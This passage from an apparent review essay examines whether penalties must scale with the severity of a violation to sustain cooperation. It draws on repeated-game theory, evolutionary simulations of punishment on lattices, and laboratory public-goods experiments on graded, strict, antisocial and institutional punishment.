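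If the buyer offers 12, the supplier takes the money and never invests again. If the buyer offers 3, the supplier refuses, both lose 10, and they return to trading at 15 in the next round. Only the smaller betrayal ends the partnership, which Mailath and colleagues acknowledge may seem counter-intuitive.

A simple penal code does less well. If the supplier ends the partnership after every low offer, the highest sustainable price is 12. Refusing every low offer isn't credible, because the supplier would refuse an offer just below the agreed price only if that price were at least 30, and the buyer loses money at any price above 20.

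But both partners also invest at a price of 12. Tailoring the punishment only changes how they share the profit. At that price, the buyer gets 8 and the supplier gets 2. In this game, a simple code can sustain investment at every level of patience where investment is possible.

Their example about bribery gives a stronger reason for tailoring. In each round, a politician can either serve two groups, who then share a benefit of 20, or offer them bribes that total 10. The bribery succeeds if either group accepts. If both groups expect to share the future benefit equally after refusing, a group offered the whole 10 refuses only if δ is at least 1/2. If the group that turned down the larger bribe gets a larger share of the future benefit, δ needs to be only 1/3. Between those values, the politician serves the groups only if the rewards are tailored. The politician's penalty is always a failed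 bribe, and only the groups' rewards for refusing vary.

### How much depends on impatience

More patient players need tailored responses less, because even a small difference in future payoffs can outweigh a large gain today. In the investment game, once δ reaches 2/3, the supplier is willing to refuse every low offer. A single response can then sustain even a price of 20, which gives the supplier all the profit.

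Mailath and colleagues argue that economists should still care about impatient players. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. With so many possible outcomes, a regulator can't use the theory to predict what a change in the rules would do.

Patience doesn't help when the punisher and the cheater have exactly the same interests. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that the punisher then can't be given a separate incentive. Ray gives an example with three players who all earn 1 if their choices match in either of two ways and 0 otherwise. Any two could hold the third to 0 in a given round, but no equilibrium leaves anyone with less than 1/4 a round on average, however patient the players are.

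Side payments can reward the punisher without also rewarding the cheater. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) studied repeated interactions in which players can voluntarily pay each other and found that simple stick-and-carrot punishments achieve everything that more complicated ones can, however patient the players are. Punishments therefore probably most need tailoring to the violation when players are impatient, respond to each other within the round, and have no easy way to compensate the punisher.

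### Punishing by mistake

In the models so far, everyone sees exactly what the others did, so players who follow the plan never have to punish anyone. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose members see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls when someone produces too much, but also when demand is weak. When it falls low enough, the firms compete for a while and then return to the agreement. Nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. If the firms ignored low prices, every member would cheat.

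When players sometimes punish by mistake, the harshest punishment greatly reduces their gain from cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.9 in the token game, and in one round out of ten the players see a shortfall although everyone contributed. They always notice real shortfalls. Without mistakes, each player earns 12 more per round by cooperating than if everyone kept their tokens. If every apparent shortfall ends cooperation permanently, the average gain falls to about 6.3 per round (giving later rounds less weight, as the players do). Stopping cooperation for only two rounds raises the average gain to about 10.2 and still deters players from keeping all 20 tokens.

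Grading the penalty can raise the average further, to about 11.0, if accidents only ever look like shortfalls of up to 14 tokens. A one-round collapse is enough to deter shortfalls of that size, so the players can reserve the two-round collapse for larger ones.

But milder punishment isn't always the best response to mistakes. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti returned to the cartel problem in 1986, and Pearce explains their result in a passage in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A cartel that punishes more mildly has to punish after a wider range of prices to keep deterring its members. Many of the added prices are poor evidence of cheating. It is more efficient to punish as harshly as possible, but only after prices that are strong evidence of cheating.

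This penalty is flat, but the expected penalty can still rise with the severity of the violation. A firm that floods the market is more likely to push the price low enough to trigger the punishment than one that slightly exceeds its quota.

People may punish for longer than they should under these theories. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory, found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones.

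### Deeper agreements

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even though penalties for breaking them are often weak or missing. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that violations mostly come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway, so governments have little reason to cheat. Deeper agreements require larger changes in behaviour, which makes cheating more rewarding, so they need stronger enforcement. On this view, a good record of compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence that governments would keep a demanding one.

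Their argument compares one agreement with another, whereas the fit-the-crime condition compares violations of the same agreement. When the penalty is the end of cooperation, a deeper agreement increases both what a player gains by cheating and what the player loses afterward. In the token game, these two effects cancel out. If the players agree to contribute 10 tokens, a cheater gains 6 once and then loses 6 a round. If they agree to contribute 20, both figures are 12. In either case, the threat of collapse deters cheating when δ is at least 0.5.

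Agreements to contribute more are harder to sustain when the benefits of cooperation grow more slowly than the temptation to cheat. Suppose each player's first ten tokens return 0.4 to everyone, as before, but the next ten return only 0.3. Contributing all 20 is best for the group and earns each player 8 more per round than if nobody contributed. But a player who keeps everything while the others contribute gains 13 in that round, so the threat of collapse works only if δ is at least 0.62. Players with a δ of 0.55 could keep an agreement to contribute ten tokens each without outside enforcement, but would need an additional penalty to keep one to contribute 20.

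## Evolutionary models

In an evolutionary model, each individual in a simulated population has a strategy, such as contributing nothing, or contributing and fining anyone who doesn't. Individuals don't need to weigh what they would gain by cheating against what they would lose later, as players in a repeated game do. Strategies that earn more become more common, because successful individuals have more offspring or because others copy them. Small random changes, called mutations, keep introducing new strategies, and the modeller looks at which ones remain after thousands of generations.

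Punishment is hard to explain on these terms. Contributing and punishing both lower an individual's payoff, so those who contribute but leave the punishing to others earn more than punishers whenever there is anyone to punish. Non-punishers should gradually replace punishers, after which free-riding becomes advantageous again. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) use a common way of calculating the payoffs from punishment in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*. In their simulations, contributing lowers an individual's payoff by 0.1. A punisher contributes and also loses 0.1 times the share of the group that defects, or contributes nothing. A defector loses 0.5 times the share of the group that punishes. In a group of only punishers and defectors, the two do equally well when a third of the group punishes.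 A defector then loses 0.17 to punishment, while a punisher loses 0.10 by contributing and 0.07 by punishing. Above a third, punishers do better and can take over. Below a third, they die out, so a few punishers have little chance of spreading in a population of defectors.

Modellers have mostly tried to solve the second-order problem by changing who interacts with whom. Some divide the population into groups that compete with each other. Others place individuals on a lattice, a grid where they interact only with their neighbours. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, show how a lattice can solve the problem. Contributors at first survive in small clusters among the defectors, and within each cluster either the punishers or the non-punishers soon take over by chance. Defectors then overrun the clusters of non-punishers, while the clusters of punishers push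 the defectors back. Non-punishers disappear because they no longer live beside the punishers who had protected them.

### Models with only one violation

In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) applied the fit-the-crime condition to all models that explain cooperation through altruistic punishment, which people carry out even though it leaves them worse off. But most of these models have only one kind of violation, so they can't include a condition that punishment must scale with the violation.

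Four of the best-known models come from Henrich and Boyd (2001), Boyd and colleagues (2003), Bowles and Gintis (2004) and Hauert and colleagues (2007). In the first two, an individual either cooperates or defects. Hauert and colleagues also let individuals stay out of the game for a small fixed income, but those who take part contribute everything or nothing. Punishers in these three models treat every defector alike.

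Bowles and Gintis come closer to modeling graded violations. In their model, selfish members choose how much to shirk, and the punishers are more likely to expel those who shirk more. The expected penalty therefore rises with shirking, although the penalty itself is always expulsion.

Most models of punishment are all-or-nothing, as Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) point out in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*. With only one level of violation, punishing worse behaviour more can only mean punishing defectors more than cooperators. The models do require this, because if both received the same punishment, it would cancel out and defectors would come out ahead by the cost of contributing. This condition is much weaker than the one Balafoutas and colleagues had in mind, since it leaves open whether someone who contributes half should be punished less than someone who contributes nothing.

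Even the weak condition fails if defectors punish contributors, which some people do in experiments. Powers and colleagues added such defectors to their model. With the figures above, contributors who punish need to make up only a third of a group to do better than ordinary defectors, but about 58% to do better than defectors who punish contributors. In their simulations of groups that formed, grew and dispersed, punishment of contributors could prevent cooperation from evolving under a range of group sizes and dispersal rates.

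All-or-nothing models can still show how large a fine should be. Helbing and colleagues ran one version in which the punishers were contributors. Cooperation rose with the fine, and when punishing cost 0.1, a fine above about 0.33 eliminated the defectors. In another version, the punishers were defectors who fined other defectors. Cooperation peaked at a moderate fine, and a very large fine worked no better than none. Because these punishers also fined each other, a large fine eliminated them and let ordinary defectors spread again. The advantage of a moderate fine in this model therefore depends on the punishers being defectors. It doesn't show that smaller violations should carry smaller fines, because all violations in the model are the same size.

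### Threshold, severity and strictness

A test of the fit-the-crime condition needs individuals who can contribute a little, a lot or anything in between. Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011), in *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, built such a model. Each individual has a contribution level and three traits that determine how it punishes:

- The threshold is the contribution it considers adequate.
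- The severity is how hard it punishes someone who contributes nothing. (This is the severity of the punishment, not of the violation.)
- The strictness is how sharply its punishment changes around the threshold.

The punishment for a contribution *c* is *p*₀ × exp(−(*c*/*c*₀)ˢ), where *p*₀ is the severity, *c*₀ the threshold and *s* the strictness. The table shows the punishment imposed by a punisher whose threshold and severity are both 10.

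| Contribution | Strictness 0 | Strictness 1 | Strictness 10 | Strictness 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a strictness of 0, everyone receives the same punishment, including those who contribute more than enough, so no one has a reason to contribute. At 1, the punishment is graded. At 1,000, the punishment is the same for every contribution below 10 and zero for every contribution above 10, which gives people a reason to contribute.

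In Nakamaru and Dieckmann's model, individuals live on a lattice of 30 by 30 sites. At the start, half the sites are empty and nobody contributes or punishes. Each individual interacts with up to four neighbours. Contributions raise the neighbours' birth rates, while contributing, punishing and being punished all raise an individual's death rate. Offspring settle on a neighbouring site if it is free and die if it isn't.

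The researchers first fixed strictness at values between 0.5 and 1,000 and let the other traits evolve, averaging the results over 50 runs. Contributions, thresholds and severity rose together, and they rose faster when punishment was stricter. The nearly flat penalty did best on this lattice.

Contributions and punishment thresholds push each other up. Once contributions differ slightly, punishers can weaken the least generous individuals nearby and make room for more cooperative ones. As contributions rise, punishers with low thresholds no longer find anyone to punish, so individuals with higher thresholds gain an advantage. Their neighbours must then contribute more to escape punishment, which makes a still higher threshold advantageous. Strict punishment speeds this up because it falls almost entirely on individuals below the threshold, whereas graded punishers also use some of their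 resources to punish those above it.

The average threshold stayed just below the average contribution throughout. Most individuals therefore met most of their neighbours' thresholds, and the harsh penalty fell on those who contributed slightly less than usual. Nakamaru and Dieckmann compare this to zero-tolerance policing. The comparison is loose because the standard in the model rises as everyone contributes more, unlike the fixed definition of a legal offence.

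Strictness also evolved to high levels when it was free to vary, even from a starting value of 0.01. But when it changed too slowly relative to the other traits, individuals kept punishing everyone almost equally and cooperation stayed low. The process also stalled when the cost of contributing or punishing rose much faster than the amount. When larger contributions cost relatively little, the lattice alone supported cooperation and punishment brought little advantage.

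Small errors in what individuals contributed, or in what their neighbours perceived, did not change the pattern. Mistakes do less damage on the lattice than in a cartel because each one harms one individual and slightly reduces one punisher's payoff, instead of suspending cooperation for everyone.

Nakamaru and Dieckmann proved that neither cooperation nor punishment evolves in this model, at any level of strictness, when individuals meet at random instead of living beside the same neighbours. In a large, well-mixed population, a punisher who removes a free-rider opens up space that anyone's offspring could fill, so punishing only reduces the punisher's own success. The severity of punishment therefore falls to zero, and contributions then fall to zero as well.

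### Neighbours and strangers

Shimao and Nakamaru obtained a different result for strangers after changing how individuals replace each other. In their model, individuals fill every site of a 50 by 50 lattice. An individual and its eight neighbours form four overlapping groups of four, and each group plays a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. Contributions range from 0 to 1, and each unit contributed returns 0.75 to the contributor. Each unit spent on punishment takes ten from its target. Individuals with lower scores are more likely to die, and the offspring of a randomly chosen neighbour replaces each one that dies.

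In the random-matching version, the computer draws eight new opponents from the whole population each time. One of them supplies the offspring if the individual dies. Everything else stays the same.

The punishment function again has a threshold, a severity and a strictness. When strictness is low, punishment falls gradually as the target's contribution rises, and even contributions above the threshold draw some punishment. At a strictness of 1,000, punishment drops almost vertically at the threshold. The main simulations began with no contributions or punishment and ran for a million generations, with 50 runs at each level of strictness.

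Strict punishment produced more cooperation among fixed neighbours, and graduated punishment produced more among strangers. Mixed versions of the model drew some opponents from the neighbours and others from the whole population. As the share of strangers increased, cooperation fell under strict punishment and rose under graduated punishment.

Punishment unrelated to the contribution (a strictness of zero) failed in both settings. Contributions reached only about 7% of the maximum, compared with about 6% on the lattice and 4% under random matching without any punishment. This is the clearest evidence in these models that punishment has to depend on behaviour. But strict punishment succeeded on the lattice, which shows that punishment doesn't have to distinguish between small and large violations.

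The reversal comes from how well punishers' thresholds match the contributions they encounter. On the lattice, the same individuals and their offspring stay close together, so thresholds and contributions adjust to each other. An individual that raises its threshold puts pressure on particular neighbours to contribute a little more, which lets them escape the whole penalty.

Strangers have many different thresholds and contribution levels. A strict punisher keeps meeting individuals below its threshold and loses the payoff needed to punish each of them in full, although it may never meet them again. A graduated punisher loses less payoff when punishing those who contribute fairly well. Its penalty also shrinks with each increase in contribution, so its targets benefit from contributing more, whatever threshold their next opponent has.

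The size of the steps matters too, since evolution in this model works through small mutations. In the table above, an individual that raises its contribution from 1 to 5 reduces its punishment from 9.0 to 6.1 when strictness is 1. When strictness is 1,000, the same increase doesn't reduce the punishment and only makes the individual poorer, so natural selection tends to remove it before its descendants can reach the threshold.

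Shimao and Nakamaru's mathematical analysis of random matching supports this explanation. They held severity and the threshold constant and asked where contributions would settle:

| Strictness | Contributions under random matching |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fall to zero |
| 0.01 | Settle at a low level |
| 0.07 to 2 | Rise to the maximum |
| High | May settle at a higher level if they start high, and this level falls as strictness rises |

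A very gentle slope is therefore enough, as long as each additional contribution reduces the punishment.

Some players punish strangers in this model, but none do in Nakamaru and Dieckmann's, because the two models differ in who fills a vacancy. Here, if a punished player dies, each of its eight opponents has an equal chance of replacing it. The punisher gives up one unit to inflict ten units of damage, so its share of the advantage is about 10/8 of a unit, slightly more than it gave up. Likewise, in the mathematical analysis, severity and thresholds rise when the damage inflicted per unit given up exceeds the number of opponents.

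Punishment spreads among strangers in this model partly because it is spiteful in the biological sense, meaning that individuals harm themselves in order to harm others more. This limits what the result implies for people. For instance, making the common pot more productive reduces cooperation in these simulations because contributors then do more to keep their rivals alive, which Shimao and Nakamaru acknowledge is counterintuitive. They suggest that death could also represent an unsuccessful person giving up a behaviour and copying someone else at random. But people often copy those who are doing well, which is a different rule. Nakamaru and Iwasa had earlier found that cooperation and punishment could not evolve together without spatial structure under an updating rule that lets high scorers reproduce more.

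The advantage of strict punishment among neighbours has somewhat broader support because it appears in both models, which use different rules. Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment would evolve in small, stable societies and graduated punishment in more fluid ones. Yet the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions in long-lasting communities that share a resource, where the same people deal with each other for years. Those communities may grade their sanctions for reasons the models leave out, such as differences in need.

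A bystander who reprimands people equally for dropping a cup or a full bag of litter, and leaves everyone else alone, resembles the models' strict punisher more than the undiscriminating one. This behaviour would violate the condition as Balafoutas and colleagues state it, but it is close to what works best on a lattice.

### Punishment in proportion to the shortfall

Other modellers assume graded punishment from the start. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment in Public Good Games*, let each player punish anyone who contributed less, spending *k* tokens for each token of difference. They chose this linear rule because people in Western laboratory experiments often punish in roughly this way. The rate *k* evolves but the linear form is fixed, so the model can't show whether a graded penalty would outperform a flat one.

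Success in this model depends on earning more than the others. In a group of four, suppose three players contribute equally and the fourth contributes one token less. The smaller pot reduces everyone's return by the same amount, so the fourth player ends up one token ahead. Each of the others then spends *k* tokens on punishing the fourth player, who loses three tokens for each one spent. The fourth player loses 9*k* in total and each punisher loses *k*, which reduces the fourth player's lead by 8*k*. Withholding the token leaves the fourth player behind only if *k* is above 1/8.

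Below that rate, contributions fall to the minimum that survival allows. Above it, players do best by matching what they expect the others to contribute, whether that is a lot or a little. Proportional punishment can therefore stabilize an existing level of cooperation without raising it.

Hetzer and Sornette found that selfish players never punish enough to cross this dividing line, but that players do if they dislike being worse off than others who contributed no more than they did. In a companion simulation, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (2013), they found that evolution favours this dislike, which leads players to punish.

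The first model predicts a rate of 1/4 for players who expect half of the others to contribute more than they do, and the median rate in three laboratory experiments was also 1/4. At that rate, three punishers together take 2.25 tokens for each token withheld. In the original token game, any penalty above 0.6 tokens per token withheld deters a selfish player who knows the penalty. The match between the predicted and observed rates is impressive support for the model's account of how much people punish. It is weaker evidence that punishment must be proportional for cooperation to last, because the model includes only proportional punishment.

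Differences between people may be a better reason to scale punishment with the violation. Iwasa and Lee (2013) studied how people manage a shared resource and concluded that graduated punishment is efficient if those people differ. Economic models of marginal deterrence support the same conclusion.

### Fines that depend on the surroundings

Some recent models vary the fine without varying the violation. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, every player on a lattice contributes either everything or nothing. Ordinary punishers always impose the same fine. Responsive punishers double both the fine and their own cost when at least half of the group contributes, which means at least three of its five members, including the punisher.

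A defector who withholds a contribution gains the same amount and does the same harm to the group no matter how many others contribute. The doubled fine therefore depends on the context of the violation rather than on the defector's gain or the harm done.

The simulations compared this rule with the opposite one, under which responsive punishers double the fine when contributors are in the minority. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4, defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of about 0.46 under the first rule and 0.54 under the second. Doubling the fine in cooperative groups works better because it concentrates punishment at the borders between contributors and defectors, rather than deep in defector territory, where punishers mostly use up their own payoffs. Defectors at the borders are more likely to switch, and each switch brings neighbouring groups closer to the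 contributor majority that triggers the doubled fine.

Lee and colleagues describe the difference as a saving of 15% over uniform enforcement, but both rules in the comparison double the fine. The difference also depends on the starting arrangement. When the simulation began with solid blocks of each strategy, the second rule needed a fine of only 0.51, and the saving shrank to about 10%.

Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, used a different trigger for raising fines. Whenever a defector converts a contributor, the remaining contributors in the affected groups raise their fines by a step. When defectors stop spreading, the fines gradually decline. With a multiplier of 2.8 and a punishment cost equal to the fine, adjustable fines led to full cooperation, while constant fines led to full defection from the same starting arrangement. Punishers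 appeared only where defectors were advancing, and they stopped paying for punishment once the threat had passed. As in Lee and colleagues' model, every defector withheld the same amount, but the fine depended on where and when they defected.

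## Laboratory experiments

In an evolutionary model, the modeller decides how the strategies punish. To find out how people punish, economists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to play games like the token game for real money. These experiments provide strong evidence that people punish worse violations more. Whether cooperation depends on their doing so is a separate question, which far fewer experiments address.

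### Do people punish larger shortfalls more?

Fehr and Gächter ran the token game with 112 students in early 1996. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the computer reshuffled the others after every round. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10% of what the target had earned that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and the price rose to five tokens for each of the last two.

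Players never learned who had punished them, and the screen listed the other members in a random order, so nobody could build a reputation. Selfish players would have no reason to punish or contribute, but the students did both. In the final round, average contributions in the fixed groups were 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without. In the reshuffled groups, they were 12.3 with punishment and 1.9 without.

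Players punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's average. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while players within two tokens of the others' average received far fewer. Each additional token of shortfall added 0.42 points in the fixed groups and 0.24 in the reshuffled ones.

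Converting the points into tokens gives a rough idea of the incentive. When everyone contributes 20 tokens, each player earns 32, so 0.42 points takes away about 1.3 tokens, more than twice the 0.6 that a player gains by withholding one. When everyone contributes 12, each earns about 27, so 0.24 points takes away about 0.66 tokens, barely more than the gain. This may be one reason why the fixed groups climbed to nearly full contribution while the reshuffled groups stalled at about 12. Fehr and Gächter proposed another possible reason, that people who stay together can settle on a common standard.

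Some of the grading came from the rules of the game, which would have made the penalty grow with the shortfall even if punishers had given every violator the same number of points. Each point removed a percentage of the violator's earnings, so three points cost a lone full free-rider 13.2 tokens (30% of 44) but someone who withheld a single token only 9.8 (30% of 32.6).

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports an experiment with 240 students in which no two players met more than once. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target, whatever the target had earned. Players still punished each other, and they punished larger shortfalls in contributions more heavily.

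The economists who staged the littering at German railway stations later used both experiments to predict how strongly bystanders should respond to the severity of a violation. In the first experiment, players spent about 2.25 times as much on punishing large shortfalls (more than eight tokens below the others' average) as on punishing small ones. In the second, they spent between 2.3 and 3 times as much.

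In the first experiment, spending overstates how steeply penalties rose, because later points cost more. A punisher who spent nine tokens instead of four spent 2.25 times as much but assigned only five points instead of three. In the second experiment, the penalty rose in proportion to spending.

Anger probably explains much of this pattern, and angry players don't need to calculate what would deter a free-rider. Fehr and Gächter found that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and that these emotions were stronger the further the free-rider fell below the group's standard.

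People also grade their disapproval when it has no financial effect. In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) let players send each other points that expressed disapproval but took no money from anyone. Players sent more points to those who contributed less. Contributions rose at first by about as much as they did with monetary punishment, though monetary punishment led to higher contributions over time. The points couldn't make free-riding unprofitable, so they must have worked through shame or by letting free-riders know what the others expected. Because the players chose how many points to send, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading either.

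### Punishing contributors and punishing back

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, some players punished people who had contributed more than average. In a questionnaire afterwards, players suggested that some punishers had made mistakes and that some wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. They suggested that others were free-riders who expected the contributors to punish them, or who had already received punishment points and guessed who had sent them.

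Researchers call the punishment of contributors antisocial punishment, and it is common in some places. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the token game in 16 cities, with fixed groups and the same price for punishment everywhere. Participants punished free-riders in every city, but how much they punished contributors varied enormously. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about six tokens in Athens, where antisocial punishment was frequent, to about 18 in Boston, where it was rare.

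Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way that wrongful convictions do. Suppose a full free-rider loses 15 tokens to punishment and a full contributor loses 5. A player who switches from free-riding to contributing then avoids 10 tokens of punishment but gives up 12 tokens by contributing, so free-riding still earns more.

Players in most of these experiments couldn't identify their punishers, which protected the punishers from revenge. Nikiforakis (2008) removed that protection in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* by adding a stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. About a quarter of all punishments drew retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

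Retaliation adds a cost to punishing that the punisher doesn't know in advance. If one token of punishment had a one-in-four chance of provoking a reply that cost the punisher three tokens, its average cost would rise from 1 token to 1.75. Peers who care about that cost may punish less than deterrence requires, however strongly they feel that worse violations deserve more punishment, while an institution that applies a rule automatically doesn't have this problem.

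### When a rule sets the penalty

Experiments with peer punishment can't easily show whether scaling penalties to the violation matters for cooperation, because the players choose the penalties themselves. A group that scales its penalties carefully may also be more patient or better at agreeing on a standard, and either could explain why it cooperates. A better design has the experimenter set the penalty for each level of violation, or at least restrict which penalties the players can choose.

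Several experiments have scaled the punishment with the violation. In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000) tested a rule that charges players who contribute less than the average, in proportion to the difference, and pays those who contribute more. If the rate in the token game is 0.65 for each token above or below the average of the other three players, withholding a token gains a player 0.6 but costs 0.65. A selfish player therefore contributes everything, whatever the others do.

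This rule needs no outside money because the charges exactly cover the payments, and it collects nothing when everyone contributes the same amount. If all four players keep everything, nobody pays, but each would gain 0.05 by contributing one token. The incentive therefore comes entirely from the slope of the schedule and doesn't require anyone to lose money. In the experiments, contributions moved quickly and substantially towards the efficient level. However, the experiments compared this rule only with no rule, and a flat charge of similar strength might have worked as well. The results therefore support a graded schedule but don't show how much the grading contributed.

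In the experiment by Putterman and colleagues, players voted on the maximum fine and on the contribution at which it disappeared. They could even vote to penalise contributions, but most groups quickly learned to choose fines that made full contribution worthwhile. People can apparently find a steep enough schedule when they have the chance. The experiment has the same limitation, though, because every schedule on offer charged a fixed amount per token short of the chosen level. The votes therefore don't show whether a flat fine would have been less effective or less popular.

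Andreoni and Gee (2012) tested a much more selective rule in *Gun for Hire*. It punishes only the member who complies least, and only by enough that this person would rather have been second to last. Adapted to the token game, the rule would make the lowest contributor pay 0.70, plus 0.65 for each token by which they fall short of the next lowest. Players tied for last would pay 0.70 each, and nobody would pay if all four contributed 20.

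The table applies four rules to a group whose members contribute 20, 15, 5 and 0 tokens.

| Contribution | Flat fine of 13 | 0.65 per token short of 20 | 0.65 per token from the others' average | Lowest contributor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | Receives 8.67 | 0 |
| 15 | 13 | 3.25 | Receives 4.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 9.75 | Pays 4.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 13 | 13 | Pays 8.67 | 3.95 |
| Net amount collected | 39 | 26 | 0 | 3.95 |

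Under the last rule, the player who contributed nothing pays a fine of only 3.95. The player would still regret contributing nothing, because contributing six tokens would have cost 3.60 and avoided the fine. The player who contributed five would then be the lowest contributor and would want to contribute more.

A selfish player can work this out in advance. Contributing one token is always better than contributing none, since it costs 0.60 and reduces the fine by at least 0.65. If everyone reasons this way, everyone contributes at least one token, and a player who contributes exactly one is certain to be the lowest contributor or tied for lowest. Contributing two tokens is then better than contributing one, and the same reasoning repeats up to 20.

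Small fines are enough to start a group cooperating. If all four players keep everything, the rule fines them 2.80 in total, compared with 52 under a flat fine of 13, and any of them can avoid the fine by contributing one token. Keeping the group at full contribution requires the threat of a larger fine. If three players contribute 20 and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth gains 12, so the fine must exceed 12 (under this rule it is 13.70). If fines were capped at five tokens, the fourth player would still gain seven. The institution therefore needs the power to impose a large fine, even though the fines people actually pay can be very small.

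Andreoni and Gee let groups decide whether to pay for such an enforcer, and the groups chose to pay more than 70% of the time. Welfare rose by 15% to 40%. Most of that gain came from players spending less on punishing each other when they had an enforcer.

This rule conflicts with the fit-the-crime condition because a player's penalty depends on who else has violated the norm and by how much. A player who contributes five tokens pays nothing if someone else contributes none, but would pay 10.45 if the others all contributed 20. However, the lowest contributor's penalty does rise with each token withheld, so the experiment doesn't show that cooperation survives without punishment that scales with the violation.

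In *Sustaining Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Kamijo and colleagues (2014) compared absolute rules, which punish anyone whose contribution is below a set level, with relative rules, which punish members for contributing less than others in their group. These rules differ in whom they punish. Either could impose the same fine on everyone it punishes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling punishment with the violation.

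### Mild and severe fines

Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, came closer to testing how the size of a penalty should depend on the temptation. Their students played a snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a pile of snow. Either driver can clear the road for both, so each would prefer the other to shovel. But a driver whose partner refuses does better to shovel than to stay stuck, which makes cooperation easier than in the token game.

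The students played in groups of five. If at least one cooperator paid one unit to punish, every defector in the group lost a fixed fine of two or four units, depending on the version. The researchers ran each version with a low cost of cooperation (20% of the benefit) and a high cost (80%).

When cooperation was cheap, the larger fine did not detectably increase cooperation compared with the smaller one, and it lowered average earnings. When cooperation was expensive, the larger fine was much more effective. Among players who changed strategy, cooperators were more likely to cooperate again under the larger fine (50% against 27%), and defectors were less likely to defect again (22% against 50%). The smaller fine increased cooperation a little here, but players earned less on average than they did without punishment.

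This result is consistent with the minimum deterrent penalty, which rises with the temptation to defect. However, every defector within a game committed the same violation, so the fines varied between games but not between small and large violations. The result therefore gives some support for setting different fines for different offences, such as illegal parking and fraud, but it is weaker evidence about how to punish small and large versions of the same offence.

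None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of grading. An experiment could do so by putting some groups under a flat fine of 13 and others under a fine of 0.65 per token. Selfish players should contribute everything under either schedule, so the experiment would be more informative if some players had a stronger temptation to withhold, or if the institution misread some contributions. The theory predicts that the two schedules will lead to different behaviour under those conditions.

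### When punishment leaves people better off

Higher contributions do a group little good if punishment uses up the extra money. Suppose three players in one of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contribute 20 tokens each, and the fourth contributes nothing and receives the average of 6.8 punishment points. The free-rider loses about 30 tokens and the punishers spend about eight. Punishment therefore costs the group about 38 tokens, while the shortfall cost it 12. The group gains overall only if the punishment prevents more than three such shortfalls in later rounds.

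Whether punishment leaves a group better off probably depends on many features of the game at once, and most experiments change only one or two. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 of them together. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran games under 360 sets of conditions, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds. They paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that didn't.

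In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it reduced the groups' average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. The second wave repeated each set of conditions 8 to 12 times, which gave more reliable estimates. Contributions again rose, from 74% to 82%, and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, although this drop in earnings could be due to chance.

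The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one pair of conditions in the second wave, it lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81.

Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the second. They also asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to make the same predictions. None of them did better than the model, and the academics as a group did no better than laypeople.

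Communication mattered most. When the researchers scrambled the data on whether players could chat, the model's error rose by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Punishment did more good when players could talk. They may have used the chat to agree on what everyone should contribute, or to keep several people from punishing the same free-rider, though the experiment didn't test these explanations. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. The option to reward others also helped consistently.

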